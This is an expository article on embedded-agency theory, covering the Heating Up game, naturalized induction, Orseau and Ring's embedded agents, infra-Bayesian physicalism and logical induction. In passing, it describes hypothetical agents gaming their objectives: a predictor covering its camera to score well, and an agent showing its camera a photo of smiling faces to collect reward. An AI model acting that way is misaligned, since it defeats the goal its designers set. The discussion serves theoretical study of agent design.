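| Takes a prize at once | P | 1 |
| Searches for the code, overheats, settles for a prize | P | 0 |
| Types a code it already had in memory | X | 10 |
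| Searches for the code, overheats, types it | X | 0 |

The last two agents type the same code, so the program receives the same action from both and has to return the same reward. But the game gives one of them 10 and the other nothing. Adding randomness to the program doesn't help, since the odds of each reward would still depend only on the action.

The game therefore falls outside a well-known measure of intelligence, which Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. It gives an agent $A$ the score

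$$\sum_{M}2^{-\ell(M)}R_M(A)$$

where $R_M(A)$ is the total reward that $A$ collects in environment $M$, and $2^{-\ell(M)}$ is the same weight for program length as in AIXI. Since no $M$ is the Heating Up game, an agent's skill at the game has no effect on its score. AIXItl, the cut-down version of AIXI, would probably play badly. It runs all its candidate programs in every cycle, so it gives off about the same heat whether it ends up choosing P or X. If that is too much heat, it gets nothing either way.

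When Soares announced the paper online, a commenter objected that a heat sensor would solve the problem. The readings would be part of the agent's percepts, and the agent could learn which actions go with high readings, as it learns everything else. Soares replied that an agent with a high Legg–Hutter score might succeed with such a sensor, but that a high score is no reason to expect this. AIXItl almost certainly would not succeed, because it cannot consider computing less for a few cycles and so could not use the readings to cool itself down.

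An engineer could also add an action that slows the processor. The environment would then receive requests for less computing and could respond to them. This might well save the agent from this box, because engineers know that processors give off heat. But every other side effect would need its own channel, including effects that nobody has noticed, like the radio signals in Bird and Layzell's experiment. Soares was less concerned with heat than with the lack of any general way to define a set of worlds in which an agent's body matters, and to place the agent in them.

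### A predictor too big for its own world

Soares pointed out that a predictor that limits the running time of its hypotheses excludes the world that contains it from those hypotheses.

A predictor that considers every program of up to 20 bits has 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2²⁰ = 2,097,150 hypotheses. If it runs each one for a million steps per turn, it needs about two trillion steps per turn, and so does any world that contains it. But each hypothesis gets only a million steps per turn, so the predictor's own world needs about two million times too many steps to be in its hypothesis class.

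However, the predictor's hypotheses only have to produce the right percepts, and a fast program can sometimes do that without reproducing the whole world. If the camera faces a blank white wall, a program that outputs "white" every turn will predict perfectly. The gap matters when the percepts depend on a computation that takes longer than the hypotheses are allowed to run. Suppose a second copy of the predictor stands in front of the camera and displays its predictions on a screen. In general, the only sure way to know what the screen will show is to carry out the copy's whole calculation, which no program in the class can do.

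An agent inside its world must therefore form beliefs about calculations it cannot finish. Theorists call this logical uncertainty, and Soares expected any solution to depend on it.

### Naturalized induction

Bensinger's *Naturalized Induction* uses its title as the name for the open problem of building a reasoner that can regard itself, its data and its hypotheses as parts of the physical world it is reasoning about. Soares tried to say what a precise statement of naturalized induction would need to include, using Solomonoff's problem as a model.

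In Solomonoff's problem, a predictor sees a sequence of bits and states a probability for each bit before it arrives. Its score for that bit is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. With logarithms to base 2, a predictor that says 90% and is right scores −0.15, and one that says 90% and is wrong scores −3.3. The predictor's overall score is

$$\sum_{M}2^{-\ell(M)}\sum_{t}\log A_t(M_t)$$

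where $M_t$ is the bit that program $M$ outputs in turn $t$, and $A_t(M_t)$ is the probability that the predictor gave it. The formula specifies a set of worlds (all programs), a score (the logarithm) and a weighting ($2^{-\ell(M)}$). Soares left open what should replace each of them when the predictor is inside the world.

Testing the predictor on every program would be strange, since almost none of them contain it. We could limit the test to those that do, but nobody had a satisfactory definition of what it means for a program to contain an algorithm. The set of test programs must also include the real world, whatever that turns out to be. Physicists once thought the world was Newtonian. Their current theory seems to be computable to any finite precision, but it may be wrong too, and an ideal reasoner should be able to cope if it is.

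The logarithmic score also stops making sense if the predictor can affect its own data. A predictor with a robot arm could cover its camera, predict darkness forever and score almost perfectly. Soares asks whether a predictor should get credit for making its world easier to predict, or for building itself new sensors. Agents with goals have the same problem. An agent rewarded whenever its video feed shows smiling faces could get the reward by putting a photograph of smiling people in front of the lens.

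Program length is a natural measure of simplicity for weighting worlds that are programs. If the worlds are "possible realities" of some other kind, it isn't obvious what simplicity means.

Bensinger's list of subproblems includes choosing prior probabilities for bridge hypotheses, which connect what happens inside the agent to what happens in the physical world. One bridge hypothesis might be that the top left pixel is bright whenever light strikes a certain part of the sensor. The equations of physics do not refer to any agent's camera, so they do not predict percepts on their own, and AIXI's programs have to include a bridge. In the anvil example, the bridge was the code that found the camera's wires in the simulated workshop and copied out their signals.

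Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, thinks these bridges defeat the purpose of preferring simple hypotheses. She said to Daniel Filan in the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that physicists prefer short, elegant theories, but the translation from quantum fields to pixels is neither. An agent like AIXI has to learn the theory and the translation together.

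In Kosoy's example, someone throws a towel over the agent's camera, turning every pixel black. The agent might consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels go black, and then the strength of electromagnetism changes. A physicist would find this absurd because the laws of nature don't refer to that camera. But AIXI describes the world through its percepts, and "all pixels are black" is a very short description. The absurd hypothesis is therefore only slightly longer than the sensible one, so AIXI gives it non-negligible weight.

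One defence of AIXI is that a bridge adds only a limited number of bits to a hypothesis. By Solomonoff's bound, a thousand extra bits add at most a thousand bits to a predictor's total shortfall, however long it runs. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, reply that the extra bits can do far more harm to practical learners and to agents that have to act. A six-digit password adds about 20 bits to the description of a world, but an agent that gets a reward only for entering the right password may need a million attempts. The bound for prediction therefore doesn't carry over to action. Bridges may still be easier to find than passwords, because ordinary percepts reveal a lot about how a camera works.

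### An agent made of bits in the world's memory

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), published three years before Soares's paper, Orseau and Ring gave the first formal definition of an agent computed by its own world. They removed the boundary between agent and world in two steps.

They begin by moving the agent's program into memory that the world can overwrite. Let $\pi_t$ be the program in that memory at step $t$. It writes a proposal $\pi'_t$ for what the memory should contain next, and the world responds with $\pi_{t+1}$, which is what the memory actually contains next. The world might leave the proposal alone, install an engineer's upgrade or fill the memory with garbage. Separate actions and percepts are no longer necessary, because agent and world can both leave messages in the shared memory. If $h$ is the record of all earlier steps, the value of having program $\pi_t$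 is

$$V(\pi_t,h)=\sum_{\pi'_t}\pi_t(\pi'_t)\sum_{\pi_{t+1}}\rho(\pi_{t+1}\mid h\pi_t\pi'_t)\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(h\pi_t\pi'_t\pi_{t+1})+V(\pi_{t+1},h\pi_t\pi'_t)\big]$$

The outer sum runs over the proposals the program might make, and the inner sum runs over what the world might do with them. The distribution $\rho$ gives the probability of each of the world's responses, $u$ is the utility of the history so far, and $\gamma_t$ is a weight that keeps the total finite. Unlike AIXI, this agent could in principle predict that an anvil will replace its program with something else.

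But the factor $\pi_t(\pi'_t)$ still comes from outside the world. A separate machine with unlimited speed works out what the program proposes, so thinking takes no time and gives off no heat. In the second step, Orseau and Ring let the world do this computing too. They replace $\pi_t(\pi'_t)$ with the probability that the world, following its own laws, turns the bits $\pi_t$ into the bits $\pi'_t$. Both sums now describe the world's behaviour, and they merge into one:

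$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{l}}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{1:t})=\sum_{\pi_{t+1}}\rho(\pi_{t+1}\mid\pi_{1:t})\,\big[\gamma_{t+1}\,u(\pi_{1:t+1})+V(\pi_{1:t+1})\big]$$

Here $\pi_{1:t}$ is the sequence of memory contents from step 1 to step $t$, and $\Pi^l$ is the set of programs of at most $l$ bits. Someone writes a program of up to $l$ bits into the world's memory, and the world then runs without further intervention. The formula has no time limit because the world determines how much computation the program gets. It needs a length limit because otherwise the best program might be infinitely long.

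This formula can express the Heating Up game. Suppose a designer who thinks there is a 20% chance that the thermometer is broken must choose between a program that takes one prize and a program that searches for the code at full speed. If utility is the number of prizes, the first program has an expected utility of 1 and the second has 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the designer should install the second. If the chance of a broken thermometer is 5%, the search has an expected utility of 0.5 and the single prize is better. Another option is a program that searches slowly and lets the processor cool between attempts. In Hutter's framework, that program is indistinguishable from one that runs the processor hot but sends the same actions.

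Orseau and Ring's illustration uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which each cell is on or off and changes according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. The agent is a square of $l$ cells, and the designer sets their starting pattern. Part of that pattern is the agent's "heart", and the utility is 1 while the heart survives. Small moving patterns called gliders may come in from outside and destroy it. The best starting pattern is the one whose heart is likely to last longest, and it may have to detect and dodge gliders. After the first few steps there may be no clear line between the agent and the rest of the grid.

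This framework also shows how hard it is to score embedded agents. If a world's rewards can depend on an agent's code, then for any agent there is a world that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives all others a reward of 1. So no agent can do as well in the long run as every other agent in every world.

Soares objects that the formula starts from $\rho$, which must already contain everything we believe about the world. He grants that the formula describes the task facing designers of an embedded agent, but thinks we learn little from it about naturalized induction, where the question is what $\rho$ should be. The thermometer example supports his point, since the choice of program depended entirely on a probability that the designer supplied. Orseau and Ring themselves say that "we greatly lack insight into ρ".

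They also acknowledge that the only real choice in the model is the programmers' choice of the first program. The programmers are part of the world too, but the formula does not describe how they think. It calculates the value of every possible program and selects the best one, which may or may not reason about itself. The designer, rather than the agent, now has to do the unbounded calculation. The model defines what would make a program good without explaining how a good program would cope with being smaller than its world.

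Another drawback is that the formula has very little structure. Stuart Russell had earlier defined the best agent as the best program for a given machine, with a separate environment and visible actions. Orseau and Ring concede that their framework might be a step backward from Russell's for AI systems with narrow tasks, because it hides the exchange between agent and world inside $\rho$. Their framework lets us ask where the agent ends or what it means for the agent to die, but it doesn't settle either question. Kosoy told Filan that the approach had problems and was never widely adopted.

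### Sets of distributions

A Bayesian agent has to assign a probability to everything its world might do, and Kosoy argues that an agent smaller than its world cannot do this accurately. Her alternative, infra-Bayesianism, therefore lets a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions.

In an earlier interview with Filan, she described a world that is an endless sequence of bits. Suppose the bits in even positions are always 0, and the bits in odd positions follow a rule too complicated for the agent to compute. An infra-Bayesian agent can have the hypothesis "the even bits are 0", which is the set of all distributions that give this probability 1, so it allows any behaviour of the odd bits. An ordinary Bayesian agent has to guess the odd bits as well. If all its guesses are wrong, it may not learn the simple rule, because each of its hypotheses gains or loses weight according to how well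 it predicts all the bits together.

The agent calculates each action's expected utility under the distribution in the set that is least favourable to it, then picks the action with the highest result. Suppose it knows only that a coin's chance of landing heads is between 0.3 and 0.45, and someone offers it a ticket for 0.35 that pays 1 on heads. An agent that averaged over the range would put the chance at 0.375 and buy the ticket. The infra-Bayesian agent uses 0.3, calculates an expected loss of 0.05 and declines. As long as the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected utility is guaranteed to be at least as high as the worst case it calculated.

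This avoids the arithmetic problem with the two million programs. The set of all worlds in which the even bits are 0 includes worlds that take trillions of steps per turn, but the agent can use this set as a hypothesis without simulating any of them. At least one set that the agent considers must still contain the true world, but this condition is much easier to meet than having an exact description of that world. However, a hypothesis that leaves a lot open may guarantee very little.

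### Which programs the universe is running

Kosoy and Appel use these sets to build a theory of naturalized induction, which they call infra-Bayesian physicalism. Each hypothesis covers both the physical history of the universe and the output of every program, and the two are connected. For example, if a laptop is running a long calculation, you may not know the answer, but you know the screen will show it.

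They use such connections to define what it means for a universe to run a program. The definition compares what the physical world would be like if the program's output were 0 with what it would be like if the output were 1. If the two worlds differ, the universe is running the program; otherwise, there is no reason to think it is.

There are also cases in between. Suppose a lamp would be red with probability 0.9 if the program's output were 0, and with probability 0.2 if it were 1, and would otherwise be green. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 for red and 0.1 for green, or 0.3 in total. Kosoy and Appel prove that, if the agent has no idea what the output is, the probability that the universe is not running the program is at most the overlap, so here the program is running with probability at least 0.7.

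The method does not work with ordinary probabilities, because applying it to a single distribution implies that more or less every program is always running. Kosoy explains informally that if you ask whether the universe is running "2 + 2", the answer is always yes. To ask what depends on a program's output, the agent has to treat that output as undetermined, which a set of distributions allows.

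An agent that knows its own source code can use this test to find itself. Its code is a program that takes a history of percepts and actions and returns the next action. To work out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent considers what its code would return with "red room" as the input. If the physical world would differ depending on whether the code returned "lift the left hand" or "lift the right hand", then the universe is running the code on that input, and the agent should expect to see a red room. The agent needs no separate bridge hypothesis. The towel is also no longer a problem, because a law of physics that made an exception for one camera would have to include a long description of that camera.

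AIXI could in principle learn to reason in the same way, since its hypothesis class is so large. But a program that imitated a physicalist's beliefs would have to include the agent's source code, and a highly intelligent agent's code is long. Kosoy and Appel expect such an agent to need a lot of data to learn physicalism if it starts with a Cartesian prior. This supports Bensinger's suspicion that AIXI's bias is hard to unlearn, though it leaves open how much data would be enough.

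Physicalist agents can also consider how they came to exist, which is meaningless to AIXI because AIXI's hypotheses begin with its first percept. A theory like evolution gains support if it predicts that the agent's code will run somewhere, regardless of how many copies run. Kosoy thinks there is no clear way to count copies, since a computer that performs every calculation twice to catch errors could be counted as running one copy or two.

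Under the theory, if someone simulates the agent with memories of a past that never happened, the agent does not count what it does in the simulation as its own choice. Otherwise it could never trust what it had learned. It is unclear how the theory would handle the Heating Up game, because the theory's agents compare policies by supposing different outputs for their code, and two programs with the same outputs can give off different amounts of heat.

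The theory puts strange limits on what its agents can want. Their goals refer to computations, so an agent that wants diamonds wants the universe to run a simulation of physics with diamonds in it, and a simulated diamond is as good as a real one. The agent also cannot want a program not to run. However closely it examines the world, a more detailed description might reveal that the program is running somewhere. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it would have to assume that the program was running no matter what it did.

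Kosoy and Appel use the term "monotonicity principle" for the claim that, other things being equal, running more programs can never make things worse. It follows that destroying the universe is the worst possible outcome, and that creating another world is never bad, even if everyone in it suffers. Most people would disagree. Kosoy and Appel suggest that humans may not be perfect physicalists, that something may be wrong with the theory, or that we should accept these conclusions. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a post from April 2025, describes the principle as the theory's biggest limitation and offers new definitions without it.

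By 2021, Kosoy and Appel had established the basic mathematics and checked that, under certain assumptions, the theory agrees with the Cartesian one when there really is a boundary. They had not proved that a physicalist agent learns faster or makes fewer mistakes. A year later, Kosoy reported little progress on the open problems but no new flaws. Readers had trouble getting far enough into the theory to look for flaws, and one described "a giant wall of math that you have no intuition for".

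### The big world hypothesis

Researchers who study continual learning have approached the size problem more practically. According to their big world hypothesis, the world is so much bigger than any agent that the agent may be unable to learn the best policy, and should keep adjusting an approximate one instead. Experimenters often imitate this by restricting an agent's memory or computing power. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, derive the restriction from the agent being inside the world. They say that Orseau and Ring did not consider how an agent with limited capacity learns.

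The agent's world is like the Game of Life, with infinitely many cells that all follow the same local rule. This world can carry out any computation. The agent is a finite group of these cells, some for inputs, some for outputs and some for its internal state. Because it is finite, it has a limited number of states. An agent with ten on–off internal cells, for example, has only 1,024 internal states. If its input never changes, it must repeat itself within 1,024 updates, so there are long patterns that it cannot produce.

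Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such an agent is equivalent to an ordinary learning agent in a partly hidden environment if its input cells are exactly the surrounding cells that can affect its internal state before the next update. The boundary that Hutter assumed then follows from how the cells are arranged. This definition of "input" is very broad. If a glider wrecks the agent, the glider counts as an input and the wreckage counts as the agent's new internal state, so the model can represent the damage but does not distinguish it from learning.

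They then propose a goal that rewards an agent for continuing to adapt. Let $K(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$, and $K(x\mid y)$ the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ when given $y$. The agent's "interactivity" is

$$K(\text{future behaviour})-K(\text{future behaviour}\mid\text{past behaviour})$$

where behaviour includes both inputs and outputs. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to 0, because its future is simple. One that flips coins also scores close to 0, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. To score well, an agent's behaviour has to be complicated but predictable from what came before.

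The main theorem is that an agent's maximum interactivity is roughly proportional to its capacity. If the capacity is $C$, the maximum lies between $\alpha C$ and $C$, give or take a constant, for some fraction $\alpha$ below 1. The upper limit holds because a short description of the agent's machinery is also a short description of whatever the machinery produces. This argument is convincing when the agent's inputs are its own earlier outputs, but less clear when a complicated world supplies them.

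It is also doubtful that interactivity measures adaptation, a thesis Lewandowski and colleagues themselves call speculative. A machine that repeated the same 1,000 random bits over and over would score almost 1,000, even though it never learns anything. This is because its next 1,000 bits take about 1,000 bits to describe from scratch but hardly any given its earlier output.

The version Lewandowski and colleagues use in practice avoids this problem. The agent's score is the difference between the errors of two predictors of its behaviour, one frozen and one that keeps learning. Once a predictor has learned the loop, freezing it doesn't change its errors, so the score is 0. They prove that an agent with this goal does worse if it stops learning, but this is largely built into the goal, since an agent that stops updating its predictor automatically scores 0. The theorem doesn't show that an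 agent with some other goal, such as collecting prizes, would need to keep learning.

The experiments tested the idea on agents that have no outside world and see only their own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. A neural network chose the actions to raise the score, while a simple linear predictor tried to predict them. Some networks used ReLU, a common nonlinear function, and others had only linear layers. The ReLU networks soon lost their score, and their actions showed no predictable pattern. The linear networks kept theirs by producing slowly changing waves. A frozen predictor could follow these waves for a short time, and one that was still learning could keep following them. Making the linear networks wider raised the score slightly, and adding layers raised it a lot.

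## The digit of pi and reasoning without logical omniscience

Standard probability theory gives an agent no way to be unsure about a calculation it hasn't finished. If you haven't looked up the 87,653rd digit of pi, a probability of about 10% seems right for the claim that it is a 7, since you have no reason to favour any of the ten possible digits. But the axioms of probability allow only 0 or 1.

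### Why a perfect Bayesian already knows the digit

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, distinguish empirical uncertainty from logical uncertainty. Suppose you know exactly which program a computer is running, but not what it will output. If the input depends on a coin toss you didn't see, your uncertainty is empirical. You can't work out how the coin landed by thinking, but Bayes' rule deals with this kind of uncertainty well. If instead the program checks whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, and you haven't done the calculation, your uncertainty is logical, and you could find the answer just by thinking.

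Let $\varphi$ be the claim that the digit is a 7, and suppose that $\varphi$ is true. Then $\varphi$ follows from the definition of pi and the rules of arithmetic, so it holds in every logically possible case. Every statement therefore implies $\varphi$, including 1 + 1 = 2.

The axioms also require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If A implies B, then B can be true in two ways: along with A, or without A. These exclude each other, so their probabilities add up:

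$$\Pr(B)=\Pr(A)+\Pr(B\text{ and not }A)\ \ge\ \Pr(A)$$

Let A be 1 + 1 = 2 and let B be $\varphi$. If the digit is a 7, a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of $\varphi$ as of 1 + 1 = 2, which has probability 1. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument gives "not $\varphi$" a probability of 1, and so $\varphi$ a probability of 0.

The argument applies equally to digits that no physical computer could compute. This is the logical omniscience that AIXI's equation assumes.

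### Good, Savage, Hacking and old evidence

Garrabrant and colleagues trace the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who described it in 1950. Probabilities are coherent if they obey the axioms, and Good proposed a weaker form of coherence for people who cannot see every consequence of their beliefs.

In 1967, Leonard Savage asked for an extension of probability theory that would include the cost of thinking, since working out a remote digit of pi can cost more than any bet on it is worth. The idea of falling back on how often similar claims are true, which gives 10% for the digit, also goes back at least to Savage. Also in 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested that a person's probabilities need to respect an implication only once that person has proved it. You could then keep the probability of $\varphi$ at 10% until you calculated the digit.

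Hacking's proposal removes the contradiction, but it leaves open what to believe before there is a proof. It permits a probability of 10% for $\varphi$, or 99%. Suppose a slow program has returned 0 for each of the first thousand inputs. That is some reason to expect 0 for the next one, but Hacking's rule doesn't specify how strongly to expect it.

Clark Glymour reached the same difficulty from the history of science in 1980. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity gives the right figure, and physicists took this as strong support for his theory. Bayes' rule can't explain why. If $T$ is the theory and the evidence $E$ is already certain, then

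$$\Pr(T\mid E)=\frac{\Pr(T\text{ and }E)}{\Pr(E)}=\frac{\Pr(T)}{1}=\Pr(T)$$

and the evidence gives the theory no support at all. Daniel Garber named this the problem of old evidence in 1983, and suspected that a solution to logical omniscience would help with it. The discovery in 1915 was that Einstein's equations implied the known orbit, which is a logical fact. A perfect Bayesian would have known this all along. In 1990 Ellery Eells found flaws in both Garber's arguments and Hacking's solution.

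### Why patching the axioms fails

No program obeys the axioms for a theory as rich as arithmetic, so we can't use one as an alternative to relaxing them.

Suppose a program could calculate the probability of any sentence of arithmetic to any accuracy, giving 1 to every theorem and 0 to every sentence that arithmetic refutes. We could then write another program, $q$, that uses it to estimate the probability of the sentence "$q$ outputs 1" to within 1/4. (A standard construction lets a program refer to its own code.) $q$ outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise.

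Either way $q$ stops, so we can prove its output in arithmetic by going through the calculation. Both possible outputs lead to a contradiction. If $q$ outputs 1, the sentence is a theorem and has probability 1, so the estimate was at least 3/4 and $q$ should have output 0. If $q$ outputs 0, the sentence has probability 0, so the estimate was at most 1/4 and $q$ should have output 1.

In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) study how far this problem extends. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted an inductive logic whose language was rich enough for science and whose probabilities people could use. In 1982, Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proposed probability assignments that give every truth of arithmetic probability 1, whether or not anyone can prove it. Mercier and colleagues show that no formula of arithmetic can define such an assignment, so no program can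 compute one. If a formula could, "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible.

Gaifman and Snir avoided the problem by requiring a definition only for the probabilities of simple empirical sentences. Mercier and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of including arithmetic. Their weaker version requires only that the probabilities agree with what can be proved from the axioms. These probabilities can be defined, but no program can compute them.

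Another option is to start with a computable set of beliefs that are not fully coherent and apply Bayes' rule each time someone proves a theorem, but these beliefs may never settle. Suppose a reasoner gives a sentence S a probability of 1/2. It thinks that each odd-numbered theorem on some list has a 0.8 chance of being true if S is true, and a 0.4 chance if S is false. For the even-numbered theorems, the chances are reversed. The first proof doubles the odds on S, raising its probability to 2/3. The second halves the odds, returning the probability to 1/2. If the axioms can neither prove nor refute S, the probability can keep alternating between these values forever, even though the reasoner applies Bayes' rule correctly every time.

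This can happen because the reasoner gave zero probability to all the theorems being true together. Each pair of theorems multiplies the probability of the list so far by 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so that probability shrinks to zero. If the whole list had started with positive probability, the probability of S would have converged. But no computable prior that respects "and", "or" and "not" can give positive probability to all the theorems of arithmetic at once. If one did, a program that sampled from it would have some chance of producing a complete and consistent extension of arithmetic, which is impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues make this point about Solomonoff's prior, and warn that its conditional probabilities "may misbehave" if it is updated on the axioms of arithmetic one at a time.

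### A bookmaker who knows one more theorem

The classic argument for obeying the probability axioms is about betting. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti treated your probability for a claim as the price at which you would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. If your prices break the axioms, a bookmaker can offer you a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses you money whatever happens. For example, if you price heads at 60 cents and tails at 50, the bookmaker can sell you both tickets for $1.10 and pay you only $1 however the coin lands.

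Now suppose you price $\varphi$ at 10 cents. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit and found a 7 can buy tickets from you at 10 cents and collect 1 dollar on each. If the digit is anything else, the bookmaker can sell you tickets that will never pay. The bookmaker takes no risk either way. You would have to be logically omniscient to be safe from every such bookmaker, a standard Eells thought implausibly strong.

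It seems harsh to call someone irrational for not knowing one digit of pi. Losing money forever to the same simple betting strategy is a better sign that something is wrong with their beliefs. Hacking and Eells had both called for a weaker betting standard for rationality, and Garrabrant and colleagues supplied one.

### Sentences as shares

In January 2015, MIRI's *New report* announced a paper in which Soares and Benja Fallenstein found that there was still no satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty. The next year, Garrabrant and colleagues, also at MIRI, proposed a partial solution called logical induction.

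They treat each sentence as a share worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents corresponds to a probability of 10%. A market is a program that sets a price for every sentence each day. A deductive process gradually publishes theorems. On day $n$, for example, it might publish every theorem that has a proof of at most $n$ characters from Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers.

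The bookmakers are now programs called traders. Each day, a trader sees the current and past prices and decides how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example of a trader that understands basic arithmetic and doubts the market's confidence in Goldbach's conjecture, which is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes:

| Sentence | Price | Order |
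|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 90 cents | buy 4 |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2 | 5 cents | sell 3 |
| Goldbach's conjecture | 98 cents | sell 1 |

The trader pays 3.60 dollars and receives 0.15 + 0.98, for a net cost of 2.47. The four shares of 1 + 1 = 2 are worth 4 dollars, and the trader owes nothing on the false sentence. The trader makes a profit without knowing whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. If it is true, the trader owes 1 dollar on it and the profit is 0.53. If it is false, the profit is 1.53.

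We also need a way to value shares in sentences that are still undecided. A "world" labels every sentence true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not". On day $n$, the possible worlds are those that agree with $D_n$, the theorems published so far. If $T_i$ is the trader's order on day $i$, including the cash it paid or received, then its net worth in world $W$ is $W(T_1+\dots+T_n)$. The trader exploits the market if the set

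$$\big\{\,W(T_1+\dots+T_n)\ :\ n\ge 1,\ W\text{ agrees with }D_n\big\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, it can make unlimited gains while risking a limited amount.

Suppose the market always prices 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents, and the theorem appears on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day has spent $4.50 by day 9, which is the most it can lose. From day 10 on, every share is worth $1 in every possible world, so its profit grows by 50 cents a day forever.

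A trader can profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem, but neither A nor B is. If A costs 20 cents and B costs 30, ten shares of each cost 5 dollars. Once "A or B" has been proved, the shares are together worth at least 10 dollars in every possible world.

A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. "Efficiently computable" means the trader takes no more than some fixed power of $n$ steps, such as $n^3$, to work out its strategy for day $n$. The bookmaker who knows the 87,653rd digit can still win money from a logical inductor, but only a limited amount.

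### How to build the market

The sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" is true if its price is 40 cents, and a share is then worth 1 dollar. If its price is 60 cents, the sentence is false and a share is worth nothing. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 or above would trade at every price, so no price could balance the market. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require a trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. Under this rule, a trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must do neither at some price in between.

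They prove that a logical inductor exists by building one. They first limit each trader's losses, by scaling down its orders so that it can never lose more than a budget of $b$ dollars. Then they combine all the traders into a single trading firm. A program can list every efficient trader, and the $k$-th one joins the firm on day $k$. The firm includes a copy of it for every whole-number budget $b$, and multiplies that copy's orders by $2^{-k-b}$. In total, the firm can lose at most

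$$\sum_{k\ge1}\sum_{b\ge1} b\,2^{-k-b}=2\text{ dollars}$$

If any trader exploits the market, so does one of its copies. The firm receives a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited profit and loses at most 2 dollars on the others, so it exploits the market too. We therefore only need to find prices that the firm cannot exploit.

To find them, we can imagine raising the price of every sentence the firm wants to buy and lowering the price of every sentence it wants to sell, while keeping all prices between 0 and 1 dollar. Because the orders are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys a sentence only at 1 dollar and sells one only at 0, so it can't profit from either trade.

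A program can't always find these prices exactly, but it can search through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the firm gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, whatever turns out to be true. The firm's total gain over all days is then at most 1 dollar, so neither the firm nor any efficient trader exploits the market.

### Prices that settle

Suppose the price of a sentence kept swinging between 30 and 60 cents. A trader could buy one share at 30 cents, sell it at 60, and repeat. After 1,000 swings, it would have made 300 dollars without ever risking more than 30 cents. The profit comes from the changes in price, so it doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true.

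To keep its orders continuous, the trader has to buy and sell gradually. It could start buying when the price falls below 40 cents and own a full share by 35 cents. It could then start selling above 50 cents and finish by 55, still making at least 10 cents per swing. It also has to limit itself to one share at a time. If it bought 10 shares in the first swing, 100 in the second, 1,000 in the third and so on, its possible losses would have no limit, so it would not count as exploiting the market.

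The trader's calculations are easy, so no logical inductor can have a price that moves like this. The same argument works for any other pair of prices, so the price of every sentence must converge. The reasoner that applied Bayes' rule after each proof fails this test, because a trader could keep buying S at 50 cents and selling it at 67.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting prices are also coherent, meaning that they are 1 for every theorem, 0 for every sentence the axioms refute, and a consistent set of probabilities for the rest. If the price of a theorem stayed at 95 cents, a trader could buy a share every day after the proof appeared and gain 5 cents each time. Traders could profit in a similar way if the probabilities of sentences that exclude each other didn't add up correctly.

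This is compatible with the earlier proof about the program $q$. A program can calculate the prices for any given day, but they are not fully coherent. The limiting prices are coherent, but no program can calculate them to a guaranteed accuracy.

### Learning ahead of proof

Logical inductors can do much better than being right about theorems eventually. A simple program could manage that by pricing every sentence at 0 dollars and raising a sentence's price to 1 dollar when a proof of it appeared.

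Let $\varphi_1,\varphi_2,\dots$ be a list of theorems that a program can write down efficiently, and let $P_n$ be the prices on day $n$. However long the proofs are,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}P_n(\varphi_n)=1$$

The first theorem might take one day to prove, the second 10 days and the third 100. For large enough $n$, the price of the $n$-th theorem will still be close to 1 dollar by day $n$. Otherwise, a trader could buy a share whenever one of these theorems was too cheap, wait for its proof, and repeat.

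Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms can't prove this in general, only for each particular input, where running the program settles it. A logical inductor learns to expect 0, 1 or 2 for new inputs long before the program has finished running on them. Its prices for the three outputs also come to add up to about 1 dollar, even if it can't predict which output is right. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

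The digits of pi follow no obvious pattern, so a different theorem applies to them. It doesn't give the price of a claim about a particular digit on a particular day. The 87,653rd digit is easy to calculate, so the price of any claim about it will soon go to 0 or 1. An efficient trader could even calculate the $n$-th digit by day $n$. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider digits much further along, at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that its value at 4 is already too large to write out.

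Garrabrant and colleagues call a list of sentences pseudorandom if there is no efficient way to pick out a subset that is true more or less often than the rest in the long run. If the claims that these remote digits are 7s are pseudorandom and true 10% of the time, their prices on day $n$ approach 10 cents. If the price stayed at 7 cents, a trader could buy one share in each of ten claims for a total of 70 cents and expect one of them to pay a dollar. The researchers assume, but don't prove, that the digits are this hard to predict.

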